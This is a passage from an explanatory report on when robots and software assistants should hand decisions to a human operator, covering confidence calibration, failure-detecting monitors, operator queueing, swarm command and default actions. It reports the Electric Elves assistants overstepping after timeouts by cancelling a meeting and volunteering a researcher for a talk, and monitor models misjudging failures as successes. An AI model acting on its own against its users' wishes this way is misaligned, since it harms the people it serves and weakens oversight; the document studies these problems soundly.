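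The detectors' F1 scores combine the share of failures caught with the share of warnings that were correct. On a physical arm steered by one model, the SAFE detector scored 0.41, averaged over a range of threshold settings. A program that labelled every attempt a failure would have scored 0.73, because so many attempts failed. Adding recordings with varied scenes and wordings to the detector's training and calibration data raised its score to 0.54. With a second model, the detector scored 0.75 before the change and 0.81 after it, while labelling every attempt a failure would have scored 0.77. Varied data therefore helps, but engineers have to anticipate which kinds of variation to include.

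A robot's confidence estimate can also become outdated during a mission. *I'm Confident This Will End Poorly* (2022), by Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed, and *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (2024) both examine how robots might assess their own proficiency. In *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance* (2022), a robot reported before each task how confident it was of meeting the user's expectations. Participants took more control when that confidence was low, and fewer tasks failed. But the tasks were short and simple. In longer or more complex tasks, the initial assessment can quickly become outdated, and the person may then push the robot beyond its abilities.

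An adversary makes the problem worse, because calibration describes how often a robot is right over the cases it happens to meet, and an adversary can choose those cases. Someone who found out that the robot in the example errs in cluttered rooms could clutter every room. The robot would then be right 59 per cent of the time while still reporting 95 per cent confidence. Suchman notes that opponents in combat "work hard and ingeniously to identify and defeat any prior assumptions" about their behaviour. A fighter who knows that a robot asks for help when it sees a weapon can hide the weapon, or can keep the operator busy by handing out broomsticks that the robot may mistake for weapons.

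### How well confidence predicts failure

Recent measurements suggest that the confidence of robot-steering models is a weak guide to failure unless engineers improve it. In *CalVLA*, Godwin (2026) tested OpenVLA, a widely used vision-language-action model, on ten kinds of tasks for a simulated arm. The model succeeded in 58 of 100 test attempts. Godwin measured how well its confidence separated failures from successes using AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen failed attempt has lower confidence than a randomly chosen successful one. The unmodified model scored 0.45, while guessing would score 0.5.

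Godwin then trained the model on pairs of moments, one from a successful and one from a failed attempt at the same task, so that its confidence would be higher in the successful one. The score rose to 0.73, or 0.74 with the version of confidence used in training, which means that the failed attempt still had the higher confidence in about one pair out of four. The average success rate fell from 58 to 55 per cent, possibly because the training also changed which movements the model chose. A small separate program that read the model's internal values scored 0.64 and did not change the robot's behaviour. The test was too small to establish which approach detects failures better.

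One reason is that these models assign probabilities to the next movement, while a trigger needs the probability that the whole task will succeed. Zollo and Zemel followed simulated robots through their tasks and found that calibration improved until about halfway, then levelled off or got worse. Towards the end, some robots had already failed irreversibly but still had high confidence in their next movement. For example, an arm that has knocked over a bottle can still have high confidence in closing its gripper, even though there is nothing left to grasp.

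In one attempt to put a wine bottle on a rack, the robot's confidence dropped sharply between 20 and 40 per cent of the way through, before its arm touched the bottle. If a confidence threshold had triggered a request for help at that point, a person might have taken over in time. In another attempt, the robot's confidence fell below the same kind of threshold but it still succeeded, so the request would have been unnecessary.

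Competence also doesn't guarantee good calibration. Zollo and Zemel compared four models and found that two tended to be better calibrated on tasks they did well, while the other two showed no clear trend. All their results, like Godwin's, come from simulation, because collecting enough real attempts to measure calibration would be very expensive.

### The price of missing fewer cases

Difficult decisions are often rare, so even a good trigger produces mostly needless requests. Suppose a team makes 1,000 decisions during a mission and 20 of them are difficult. Its trigger catches 90 per cent of the difficult ones and also fires on 5 per cent of the rest. The team sends 18 warranted requests and 49 needless ones (5 per cent of 980), and misses 2 difficult decisions. Only about one request in four is warranted, although the trigger classifies about 95 per cent of all decisions correctly.

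Designers can lower the threshold to miss fewer difficult decisions, but the trigger will then fire on more ordinary ones too. How many more depends on how much the two sets of scores overlap. The table shows the effect of moving the threshold between the two sets, assuming that they form bell curves of equal width, a common textbook model.

| Difficult decisions caught | Missed | Needless requests | All requests | Warranted share |
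|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 18 | 34 | 47% |
| 90% | 2 | 49 | 67 | 27% |
| 95% | 1 | 98 | 117 | 16% |
| 99% | 0.2 | 269 | 289 | 7% |

Reducing missed cases from two per mission to one doubles the needless requests, from 49 to 98. Reducing them further, to one every five missions, adds another 171. All of these requests go to the same operator, who may start to ignore them.

When difficult decisions are rarer, a larger share of the requests is needless. If 2 decisions in 1,000 were difficult instead of 20, the original trigger would send about 50 needless requests for every 2 warranted ones. A team searching an abandoned warehouse might face difficult decisions this rarely, and its designers would not know the rate in advance.

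The table also assumes that difficult decisions tend to score higher than ordinary ones. This may not be true of a confident error, or of a man who has an innocent reason for carrying a rifle. If such cases get the same range of scores as ordinary ones, the trigger fires on both equally often. To catch 90 per cent of them, it would have to fire on 90 per cent of all decisions, producing 882 needless requests. Lowering the threshold is therefore of little use unless difficult decisions score at least slightly higher than ordinary ones.

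### The circularity argument

These missing signals give rise to a general objection to robots that choose for themselves when to ask:

1. Designers have robots hand over decisions that call for judgement because the robots lack that judgement.
2. To hand over such a decision, a robot must recognise that it calls for judgement.
3. Recognising this takes some of the same judgement. To treat the man with the rifle as a doubtful case, the robot must register that he could be a guard, or that the way he holds the rifle could mean surrender.
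4. A robot that lacks the judgement will therefore tend to miss the cases in which it most needs to ask.

Suchman argues that people always have to interpret military rules in the situation at hand, whereas designers must specify unambiguously when a machine should take each action. She draws on the computer scientist David Parnas, who criticised the software planned for the Strategic Defense Initiative, an American missile defence project of the 1980s. Parnas distinguished between software that carries out its specification correctly and software that can assess whether the specification applies to the conditions it is in. Engineers can use simulated tests to establish that a program follows its specification. Suchman argues that they would need repeated trials in conditions close to real use, or experience of the system in use, to establish that the specification fits those conditions.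 She argues that neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences.

Suchman writes about robots that select targets, not robots that ask for help. But "ask the operator in doubtful cases" is also a rule, and somebody or something has to interpret "doubtful". If her argument holds for a rule about whom to attack, it also applies to this one.

Recognising a hard case often takes much less judgement than deciding it, so the claim that both take the same judgement is the most questionable step in the argument. A receptionist at a clinic can send a patient with chest pain straight to a doctor without being able to make a diagnosis. Something similar happens in robots. Gu and colleagues found that the internal values of vision-language-action models carry information about success and failure that holds across different tasks, and they tested their detector on tasks it had not trained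 on. Godwin's separate program had only 4,097 adjustable values and could not have moved the arm, yet it ranked failures better than the far larger model's own confidence did.

Some grave cases also carry a visible mark. *In Defense of Virtuous Autonomous Systems*, which supports the roboticist Ronald Arkin's plans for weapons that obey ethical constraints, gives the example of hospitals with a large, high-contrast symbol on the roof. A drone can detect the symbol without weighing the value of medical care in war. The article even claims that a drone of Arkin's design would not have fired on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. That depends on the drone's sensors having a clear view of the symbol, but the basic point is sound, because the robot needs to recognise a shape whose meaning people have already decided.

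The reply therefore works where a simple cue accompanies the difficulty, but the farmer has no symbol on his roof to provide one. Failure detectors find such cues in recordings labelled as successes or failures, and these labels are much harder to get for decisions that called for judgement. For example, a robot that bursts into a bedroom and terrifies the person inside has completed its search of the room, so its log will probably record a success.

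The circularity argument gives a good account of which difficult decisions robots are likely to miss, though it does not prove that robots cannot recognise difficult decisions. They are likely to miss those where the scene looks ordinary and only its meaning makes the decision grave. Designers can get such decisions to a person by making the robot ask about a broader class that it can recognise, such as every encounter with an armed person.

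### Fixed categories

A rule that the robot must ask the operator about every armed person moves the judgement from the robot to whoever writes the rule. The robot has to detect a person and a weapon, but it doesn't have to judge who the person is. Missed cases are also easier to count. Engineers can stage a hundred scenes with armed people and check how many the robot detects, whereas to test a rule about "doubtful" cases they would first have to agree on which scenes were doubtful.

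Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) propose if-then rules of this kind for weapons. The "if" part covers conditions such as where a weapon will operate and how it will perform its tasks, and the "then" part sets the human control that the law would require for that use. They distinguish five levels of control. At the strictest level, a human selects the targets and starts every attack, while lower levels include a human in the loop and a human on the loop. People set the level for each use, so the robot does not have to judge during an encounter how much control is needed.

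A robot can also be required to refer certain kinds of decision to its operator because a human ought to answer for them. *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems*, from the International Committee of the Red Cross, reports that many people think decisions to kill, injure and destroy must not pass to machines. If a robot must refer all such decisions, it asks the operator even when it is confident but wrong about the target.

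Software can enforce some of these rules. *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, by Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, describes a program that checks each proposed use of lethal force against written constraints. If the action is not permissible, the program blocks it, notifies the planning software so it can make a new plan, and alerts the operator to the possible violation.

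The check can be no better than the description of the scene it receives. If the robot has labelled a hospital as a storehouse, a constraint against attacking hospitals will not be triggered. Broad categories also produce needless requests. In a town where many farmers carry rifles, a rule about armed people would make the robot ask the operator about every one of them.

### Monitors and disagreement

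Designers can have a second model watch the robot and raise an alarm. FailBench tests such monitors on a fairly simple question, whether a robot arm has completed its task. Navasardyan and colleagues gave 13 models 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 public collections. They scored each model by balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures it judges correctly. Guessing scores 0.5, and the best model, Gemini 3 Flash, averaged 0.77.

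The models did well when they could tell the outcome from which object had moved. They did badly when success depended on physical contact, such as whether a part was fully in its socket, and none scored above 0.60 on a set of assembly tasks. When the evidence was ambiguous, they tended to judge that the task had succeeded, which is the wrong bias for a monitor that should catch missed cases. In one recording, an arm dropped an apple on the way to a bowl, and Gemma's reasoning described the apple as clearly visible inside the bowl. Extra reasoning did not seem to help, since Gemma reasoned at greater length when it was wrong than when it was right. Cropping the picture to the relevant area helped a little, raising Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797.

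Suppose a monitor correctly classified 77 per cent of both difficult and easy decisions. In the mission with 1,000 decisions, it would catch about 15 of the 20 difficult ones and raise about 225 false alarms. Recognising difficulty may well be harder than judging a finished task. FailBench also covers only finished attempts and does not test whether a model can spot a bad plan. A monitor with the same limits could report that a robot had failed to open a door, but not that the robot should have left it shut.

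Training a model specifically to detect robot failures does not reliably make it better at doing so. All five models trained this way scored below the general models they started from, though two of the differences were tiny. One of them, RoboFAC-7B, flagged all 30 failures in one collection but also 28 of the 30 successes. Its developers had reported 80.6 per cent accuracy on a set in which 79.7 per cent of the attempts were failures, so always answering "failure" would have done almost as well. When choosing a monitor, it is therefore useful to check how often it flags ordinary cases.

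Disagreement between the robots in a team is a further source of warnings. Suppose two robots assess each decision and either can send the request. Each recognises 90 per cent of difficult decisions and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the others. If their errors are independent, together they miss only 1 per cent of difficult decisions and wrongly flag 9.75 per cent of the others. In 1,000 decisions, 20 of them difficult, that comes to 0.2 missed cases and about 96 needless requests, compared with 269 needless requests for a single trigger that misses as few.

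Independence is hard to obtain, however. In FailBench, both models in an average pair misjudged 28 per cent of the attempts that at least one of them misjudged. Models could therefore correct some of each other's errors, but a majority vote of the best three scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best alone in that comparison, and the vote scored only 0.55 on assembly with a lot of contact. A robot that asked the operator whenever any of the models disagreed would catch more errors than a vote does, but it would also make more requests. Robots in one team will often run identical software, so their errors probably overlap more than those of models from different companies.

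Different viewpoints may help a team recognise a difficult decision more than different software does. In one FailBench recording, one camera seemed to show some grapes in the gripper, while two others showed them still on the table. Gemma received all three views and judged the attempt a success. If each robot first judged its own view and the team then compared the answers, the contradiction would be harder to overlook.

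Even a single robot can compare several answers. Zollo and Zemel had a language model reword each instruction in 20 ways and averaged the resulting confidence scores, which reduced OpenVLA's calibration error by up to about 40 per cent. Averaging cancels out the accidental effects of wording, but it cannot supply a fact that is missing from every version. Similarly, three robots that look at the man with the rifle from three sides will correctly agree that he has a rifle, but their agreement cannot supply a fact that all three lack.

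### Checking the decisions that robots did not refer

To find out what a trigger missed, someone has to examine decisions that the robots made without asking. In the mission with 1,000 decisions and 67 requests, there are 933 such decisions, 2 of which should have gone to the operator. A reviewer who picks 100 of the 933 at random has about a 20 per cent chance of finding at least one of the two.

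Even if a reviewer checks 300 decisions at random and finds no missed case, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 per cent, by a standard statistical rule for samples with no hits. One per cent of 933 is about 9 missed cases, nearly half the difficult decisions in the mission. Reviewers need to pool data from many missions to assess a trigger that misses only a few cases in each.

Reviewers can do better by looking where missed cases are likely. If only 50 of the 933 decisions involved a person, and both missed cases were among them, reviewers would find both by reading those 50. This search again relies on the robot having detected the person, so they should also check a random sample of the rest, using the original video instead of the robot's labels.

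Such reviews also provide labels for judgement calls, because a person can mark a decision as one the robot should have referred. Simulators supply such labels for failure detectors but not for judgement calls. Engineers can use the marked cases to retrain the trigger or extend the fixed list, though this comes too late for the people affected by the recorded decisions. If reviewers keep finding night watchmen among the missed cases, the designers can add a rule about guards, provided they find a feature by which a robot could recognise one.

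## One operator and the requests of many robots

Every request takes some of the operator's time, including the needless ones that a cautious trigger produces. A robot may also have to wait while the operator answers its teammates' requests. The number of robots one person can serve therefore depends on how often the robots send requests and how long each one takes to answer.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

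Neglect time is how long a robot works well without attention. Interaction time is how long the operator must then spend on it before it can work well alone again. Sycara and Lewis, in *Human Control Strategies for Multi-Robot Teams*, describe a cycle in which the operator raises a robot's performance above a threshold, then leaves the robot alone while its performance declines. If the robot can detect this decline, it can end the neglect period itself by sending the operator a request.

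Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can run. The usual estimate is

fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

Suppose a robot works for 10 minutes between requests and the operator takes 1.5 minutes to answer each one. While that robot works, the operator has time to answer 10/1.5 = 6.7 requests from other robots. Adding the first robot gives 7.7, so one person could run seven robots.

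This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that the robots take turns perfectly. If they did, seven robots would need 10.5 minutes of attention in every 11.5-minute cycle, and none would wait. In practice, two robots sometimes ask at once, and at other times none asks for several minutes. The operator can't use the quiet minutes to answer requests that haven't come yet.

The estimate also leaves out the time it takes to switch between robots. An operator who turns to a new robot has to work out where it is and what it was doing. If that takes 30 seconds per request, the interaction time rises to 2 minutes and the fan-out falls to six. Handling six robots would still take nearly all of the operator's time, which is unrealistic for a soldier who may also have to fight.

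Fan-out also suggests a sharp limit that may not exist. Sycara and Lewis cite experiments in which performance per robot fell smoothly as teams grew, with no sudden drop at the fan-out number. In their model, operators can spend longer on each robot in quiet periods and leave robots alone for longer when busy, which would produce this gradual decline.

### How long requests wait

Sycara and Lewis compare the operator to the server in a queue and the robots that need attention to the jobs. A standard queueing model can show how long those robots wait. The example below uses the same averages as before, 10 minutes of work between requests and 1.5 minutes per answer, but both times now vary randomly.

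In the model, both times follow an exponential distribution, in which short times are common and long ones rare. As a result, how long a robot has already worked does not affect how soon it will next ask. The operator answers requests in the order they arrive. After sending a request, a robot stops and sends no more until it gets an answer. One robot's problems do not cause another's.

Let r be the ratio of the two averages, 1.5/10 = 0.15. With N robots, the probability that n of them are stopped is proportional to

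N! / (N − n)! × rⁿ.

For three robots, the values for n = 0, 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 0.45, 0.135 and 0.020, which add up to 1.605. All three robots are working 1/1.605 = 62 per cent of the time, so the operator is busy the other 38 per cent and completes 0.38/1.5 = 0.25 requests per minute. Each working robot sends 0.1 requests per minute, so on average 2.5 robots are working and about 0.49 are stopped. Dividing 0.49 by 0.25 gives an average stop of about 1.9 minutes, in which the robot waits 0.4 minutes for the operator and the operator takes 1.5 minutes to answer.

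| Robots | Operator busy | Average wait before the answer begins (minutes) | Robots stopped | Robots working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 60% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| 7 | 77% | 2.1 | 1.9 | 5.1 |
| 10 | 93% | 4.6 | 3.8 | 6.2 |

With seven robots, the number the fan-out estimate allows, a request waits longer on average than the operator takes to answer it. Going from five robots to ten adds only about two working robots, because most of the extra ones are waiting for the operator. The operator can answer at most one request every 1.5 minutes, which is enough to keep 6.7 robots working, however large the team is.

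The results depend heavily on what triggers a request. If needless requests cut the time between requests to 5 minutes, a team of five keeps the operator busy 86 per cent of the time and the average wait doubles to 2.2 minutes.

Waits would be shorter with more regular times and longer if requests arrived in bursts. Bursts are likely in a real building, where smoke or a radio fault can affect every robot at once. If ten robots sent requests at the same moment, the last one served would wait an average of 13.5 minutes for its turn.

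Adding a second operator cuts the average wait by more than half. If each operator takes five of the ten robots, the wait falls from 4.6 minutes to 1.1. If both answer requests from all ten robots in a shared queue, the wait falls to 0.5 minutes, because no request waits while an operator is free. But both operators must then know enough about all ten robots to answer as quickly as before.

### Which request to answer first

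Suppose three requests are waiting. One robot has found a person behind a door, and the operator will need 4 minutes to decide what to do. Another needs a route around a table, which will take the operator 1 minute, and a third needs half a minute of help with a door. If the operator answers them in that order, the robots are stopped for 4, 5 and 5.5 minutes, a total of 14.5. Answering the shortest request first reduces the total to 0.5 + 1.5 + 5.5 = 7.5 minutes.

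Handling the shortest requests first gets the most robots moving again, but it leaves the person behind the door until last. Decisions that call for judgement will often take longer than freeing a stuck robot, so this rule tends to delay the decisions the designers wanted an operator for. New short requests could keep pushing a long one back unless its priority rises as it waits.

A better rule divides the penalty for each minute of waiting by the expected length of the answer in minutes, and puts the request with the highest result first. If a minute's delay carries a penalty of 10 for the person behind the door and 1 for each of the others, the results are 10/4 = 2.5 for the person, 1/0.5 = 2 for the door and 1/1 = 1 for the table. The operator should deal with them in that order. The total penalty is 50, compared with 57 for answering the shortest requests first. This rule works only if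 the robot can tell what kind of request it is sending.

Sycara and Lewis also use waiting costs, in a model where each robot chooses when to send a request and to which operator. A robot that has rolled over may need a lot of attention and contributes nothing until it gets help. A robot that cannot pass through a narrow gap needs less help. It keeps exploring ground it has largely covered but still sends back some useful information, so its request is less urgent.

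Letting software choose the order of requests does not always help operators. Sycara and Lewis describe a first experiment in which people supervised simulated search-and-rescue robots and marked victims on a map. Participants did better when the robots reported needing help. They did worse when the display showed only the oldest request than when it showed all of them, even though all the failures took equally long to repair, so the order should hardly have mattered.

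A second experiment used four kinds of failure with different repair times and compared three displays: oldest first, shortest first and the full list. Shortest first and the full list both led to fewer false reports of victims than oldest first (p = 0.012, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference this large about 1.2 per cent of the time). They also seemed to lead to faster marking and more repaired robots, but these differences narrowly missed the usual 5 per cent threshold. People with the full list missed more victims than those with either other display (p = 0.003), so shortest first was the only display that did well on every measure. Choosing from the full list may have taken attention away from the search, though the experiment did not test this.

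### Fewer and shorter requests

Answering requests in a better order does not reduce the operator's work. In the example with ten robots, cutting the average answering time from 1.5 minutes to 1 would reduce the wait from 4.6 minutes to 1.7. Doubling the time between requests to 20 minutes would have the same effect.

Answering requests in batches can save the operator time. If the operator spends half a minute of each 1.5-minute answer understanding the scene, three requests from the same corridor take 3.5 minutes together instead of 4.5 separately. The operator may also be able to settle several requests at once, for example by allowing the robots to enter every empty office on a floor. But the first robot has to wait until there is a batch, so batching suits routine requests better than urgent ones.

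Robots can sometimes settle a problem among themselves before asking for help, as Wang and colleagues' household robots did by choosing their actions again in a different order. Teammates can also do part of the operator's work after a request. In *Towards Single-Operator Control of Tightly-Coordinated Robot Teams*, Kaminka and Elmaliach consider robots that depend closely on each other, such as three robots walking in formation. When one gets stuck, the others soon send requests too, and they stand idle until the operator solves the problem. The queueing example treats the robots as independent, so it does not cover such chains of requests.

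Their solution is to have the idle robots look for the stuck one. The robots know its place in the formation, so they first go to where it would be if it had simply fallen behind. If it isn't there, they search outwards in a spiral. They can start searching before the operator is free.

Elmaliah tested this method with 21 operators in *Single-Operator Control of Multi-Robot Teams* (2004), a master's thesis at Bar-Ilan University. Elmaliah disabled one of three robots so that it could neither move nor communicate. The operator had to spot it through the cameras of the other two, and then one of the working robots had to reach it. In the easy setup, the disabled robot was roughly where it would have been if it had just stopped. In the medium setup, it was behind the wrong teammate, and in the hard setup it was completely out of place.

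Each operator tried four methods:

- The robots searched by themselves, and the operator only reported seeing the disabled robot.
- The operator steered one robot while the other stood idle.
- Both robots searched until the operator spotted the disabled one, after which only the robot that the operator steered kept moving.
- The operator steered one robot while the other continued its own search.

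The last method was faster than steering alone, but the difference was statistically significant only in the hard setup (p = 0.019), not in the easy and medium setups (p of about 0.11 and 0.12). It was no faster than the robots searching alone in the easy setup, but much faster in the other two, where the robots' first guess about the location was wrong. Its times also varied less in the hard setup, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, compared with 16 for steering alone and 24 for the robots alone.

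The robots turned towards the likely location faster than an operator could steer them there, so the operators spotted the disabled robot sooner. The operators then drove to it faster than the cautious robots did. No setup showed a significant advantage over the method in which the second robot stopped after the sighting, so much of the benefit may come from the first few seconds.

The benefit of shared searching also depended on how quickly the operator could take control. In the main version, a robot's search paused automatically when the operator began to steer. Nine operators used a version in which they had to switch off the search by hand, and for them shared searching was no better than the other methods. The switching time, which the fan-out formula leaves out, canceled the benefit.

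The thesis also tested a way to prevent some requests. Elmaliah gave operators a simple display of the robots' relative positions, so that they could see a formation starting to break before a robot got lost. In tests with 25 operators leading a formation and 19 pushing an object with two robots, the display reduced failures and completion times. But in a smaller test with seven operators, those who had this display as well as every robot's camera view hit more obstacles on one course than those with only the camera views. Elmaliah attributes this to information overload.

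### Commanding a hundred robots

The queueing example suggests that one person can keep only six or seven robots working, but single operators have commanded swarms of about 100, mostly by giving orders to groups.

Sycara and Lewis classify tasks by how the operator's effort grows with the number of robots. When the operator deals with independent robots one by one, effort grows in proportion to their number. When the operator draws a search area on a map and the robots divide it among themselves, the effort is the same for 5 robots as for 50. When the robots depend on the operator to coordinate them, effort grows faster than their number. If two robots push a box, for example, the operator must correct one, then adjust the other to straighten the box, then return to the first.

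The US defence research agency DARPA tested large robot swarms in a programme called OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics). In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) report measurements from its final field exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell, a US Army base. They conclude that one person can supervise such a swarm.

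The operator, or swarm commander, wore a virtual reality headset and saw a model of the town with the robots moving through it. The team prepared a plan before each mission, and the commander started its phases one at a time. The commander could also issue tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building, and let the software choose suitable robots nearby. Adams told Oregon State University that the commander selects a play and makes small adjustments, like a quarterback in American football.

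To measure workload, the researchers recorded the commander's heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, along with the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software combined these into an estimate on a scale up to 100, and counted 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 were in the overload range, which is 3.1 per cent (the paper gives 3.2 per cent), or about half an hour in 17 hours.

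The overload occurred in eight of the 12 shifts and was worst when something went wrong or the tempo was unusually high. On one day, the team tried to launch 91 physical robots at once in front of visitors, and 16 per cent of the estimates in the first 35 minutes showed overload. Many robots blocked each other's paths. The commander normally lets them resolve this themselves, but that day the commander intervened early to get the swarm moving. Later in the same shift, the commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while working out which robots were still active and which needed new batteries.

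The longest spell, just over four minutes, came the next day, when the radio network kept failing. Later in that shift, drones began to fall in high winds, and colleagues pressed the commander to recall the rest while the display was not receiving the robots' positions. A workload that is acceptable on average can therefore peak when the operator's decisions matter most.

Workload also rose when the commanders had to select individual robots, which took away the benefit of group commands. One commander described feeling "red lined" when he could not trust the software to choose them. In one shift, he had to pick out the simulated drones by hand from a swarm that also included real ones, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew.

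The two commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on it for four years, so the results may not apply to ordinary soldiers. Other people watched for safety problems, changed batteries and handled much of the communication. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the software used a fixed value from an earlier model for visual workload, although one commander considered visual workload the largest part of his load. The noise meter malfunctioned in every shift, and speech data were missing for some shifts. Stress also seems to have raised the estimates of physical workload. Adams and colleagues found that the estimates rose and fell with the commanders' activity, but the exact share of time the commanders were overloaded is uncertain.

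The exercise also avoided most of the difficult decisions that arise in a real building. Printed codes stood in for fighters, bystanders and bombs, and each robot looked up the meaning of a code in a table, so no robot needed the operator to judge whether a man with a rifle was a farmer. OFFSET shows that a trained person can direct about 100 robots through a planned mission, but not that the same person could answer requests for judgement from that many.

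On the last day, the two commanders divided the team's part of the town between them, with 140 physical robots in the launch area. The researchers measured only one commander's workload, and none of the 1,046 estimates showed overload. This result fits the queueing example, but network faults stopped the robots for parts of that shift, so it is not a clean test of adding a second operator.

### When human involvement slows the robots

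An operator can also take control without a request. Bolarinwa, Giuliani and Bremner (2025), in *Should we get involved?*, simulated both helpful and disruptive involvement in teams of four, six, eight and ten robots that dismantle nuclear facilities. They tested two ways of allocating tasks, a central planner and bidding by the robots, and repeated each combination 40 times without human participants.

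The simulation calculates a robot's chance of failing at a task by adding the task's difficulty to the radiation the robot has absorbed, each on a scale up to 100, and dividing by 200. When the operator helps by steering the robot, the difficulty falls to a third of its value. For a robot with a dose of 40 and a task of difficulty 60, help reduces the chance of failure from 50 to 30 per cent. In the disruptive case, the operator takes over a robot for some other purpose, its task fails, and another robot has to do it.

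Each run contained nine jobs made up of several tasks, of which at most seven could succeed. These are the averages with central planning:

| Robots | Jobs completed without a human | With help | With disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.9 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 6.9 | 6.2 |

With four robots, help shortened the average completion time by 10 per cent and disruption lengthened it by 15 per cent. The program's assumptions determine the direction of both effects, because it makes steered tasks easier and interrupted ones fail. The comparison between team sizes is more informative, as disruption reduced the jobs completed per run by two in the team of four but by only about a quarter of a job in the team of ten, because other robots could take over.

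The simulated operator picks a robot at random and never gets tired or falls behind, so the simulation cannot show how many robots a person could manage. Bolarinwa and colleagues cite another simulation, of surveillance drones, that included human limits such as errors under high workload. There, a single operator could effectively control up to three robots.

The best-known claim that people slow robots down comes from SESU (System-of-Systems Enhanced Small Unit), a programme run by DARPA and the US Army. SESU aims to help a unit of about 200 to 300 soldiers hold off a much larger enemy, according to DARPA's *SESU* programme page. Its simulations gave software control of swarms of drones and ground robots. At an Army conference in October 2020, an unnamed expert on the programme said that "the humans constantly want to interrupt them", according to the news site Breaking Defense.

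The expert argued that sending a picture of a target, letting a person look at it and waiting for approval takes "an eternity at machine speed". Unlike the wait in a queue, this delay remains even when the operator is free, because the operator needs time to understand the picture and decide. Better scheduling cannot remove that time, so a team facing a faster opponent would have to get permission in advance or accept the delay.

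The expert predicted that "we're going to lose" if people slow the software down, but gave no figures for how often people interrupted, how much delay this caused or how many battles were lost as a result. Smithsonian Magazine's *Human Interruption Slows Down Military Robots in Simulations* states that units with more human involvement lost to those with less, but the quoted remarks do not establish this.

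The simulations also gave people little chance to be useful. Breaking Defense explains that software could recognise and deal with threats there only because the simulated world was radically simpler than a real battlefield. If the software rarely mistakes a civilian for a fighter, human checks take time and prevent few errors. In a real town, the checks would take just as long but might prevent many more errors.

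An experiment that Sycara and Lewis describe supports this explanation, although it did not involve combat. Thirty-two people guided a simulated swarm that collected information in five environments, from open ground to rooms and corridors. In open ground, the people did worse than a simple program written for the task. As obstacles increased, the program's performance dropped more than theirs, and people who could select groups of robots and give them new instructions eventually did better than the program.

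## What the team does while it waits or when the link is cut

A robot's request may go unanswered for a long time, or never be answered, because the operator is busy with other robots or the radio link has failed. A designer or commander therefore has to decide before the mission what the robot will do by default when it gets no answer.

### Four default actions

Stopping suits many ground robots, because a robot that stands still often does no harm and the operator can restart it. But a stopped robot can block an exit or be caught by a spreading fire. A drone in flight cannot wait indefinitely. A fixed-wing drone has to keep moving to stay up, and a hovering one drains its battery. A drone that has ten minutes of charge left and needs four to fly home can wait for six minutes at most.

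Electronics360's *Lockheed Martin Skunk Works showcases AI-driven mission-contingency management* (2025) describes a test that simulated fuel shortages on a drone. Within seconds, software in the ground control system worked out several new plans and showed them to the operator. A drone without a link could not receive the operator's choice, so it would need a plan stored on board.

Withdrawing protects the robot and clears the way for others, but the robot loses sight of whatever it was watching. If a robot backs away from a door, anyone behind the door can leave unseen. A drone that flies home may also lead an enemy to the people who launched it.

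Continuing the last order keeps the mission going and works well for routine questions, such as which of two empty corridors to search first. But the order may no longer fit the situation. For example, "search every room" stops being a reasonable instruction once the robot hears a child crying in one of them.

A robot can also act alone if the operator does not answer within a time limit, but it then makes a decision that its designers considered it unfit to make. The limit is most likely to expire when the operator is busiest. In the earlier example with ten robots, a request waited 4.6 minutes on average before the operator began to answer it.

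One robot may need different defaults for different requests. It can act on its best guess about a route after ten seconds of silence, but should probably hold its position outside an occupied bedroom for much longer. The rest of the team can keep searching while it waits, unless the robots depend on each other, as they do in formation.

### The Electric Elves

Researchers at the University of Southern California tried a single time limit for every request made by their own software assistants, and it failed. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes these assistants, the Electric Elves, which the group used for over six months. Each researcher had an assistant called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and offer its user as a speaker. Friday often had only uncertain information about where its user was or what the user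 intended. The user could supply this, but constant questions would have been disruptive.

The first version of Friday learned from its user's earlier answers when to decide and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, so colleagues wasted time in the meeting room without knowing whether the missing person would attend.

The group then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided by itself. Pynadath's assistant reached the limit and wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. Tambe's assistant volunteered him for a presentation he did not want to give. Another assistant postponed one meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, because it followed a learned rule that did not account for the nuisance to everyone else. A public database of AI failures now includes *Electric Elves* (2008), a retrospective on the project, under an incident about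 assistants that broke social norms.

Answering times varied widely, which was part of the trouble. On average, users took five minutes to answer a question on their workstation, an hour on a handheld device, and about two days to decide whether to give a presentation. If the times vary randomly, as in the queueing example, a five-minute limit expires without an answer in 37 per cent of cases at the workstation and 92 per cent on the handheld device.

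In the group's calculations, the five-minute limit did well when Friday's decision would be about as good as the user's, and very badly when the user's decision was worth ten times as much as Friday's.

### Transfer-of-control strategies

Scerri and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a "transfer-of-control strategy", a planned sequence that combines two kinds of step. The assistant can give the decision to someone else or make it itself, or it can change its arrangements with the team to allow more time for the decision. H stands for giving the decision to the human, A for the assistant deciding, and D for gaining time. H(5)A means that the assistant asks the human, waits up to five minutes, then decides.

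A robot outside a half-open door could follow a longer sequence. It asks the operator and waits two minutes. If no answer comes, it backs into the corridor to allow more time for a reply, staying where it can see the door without blocking it. If it still has no answer, it asks another soldier, and it decides alone only after that. The robot has to plan the whole sequence at the start because the value of each step depends on what can follow it. For example, backing into the corridor is pointless if nobody is likely to answer afterwards.

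To compare sequences, the software needs estimates of four things:

- how good each possible decision-maker's decision would be, including the harm done by a wrong one
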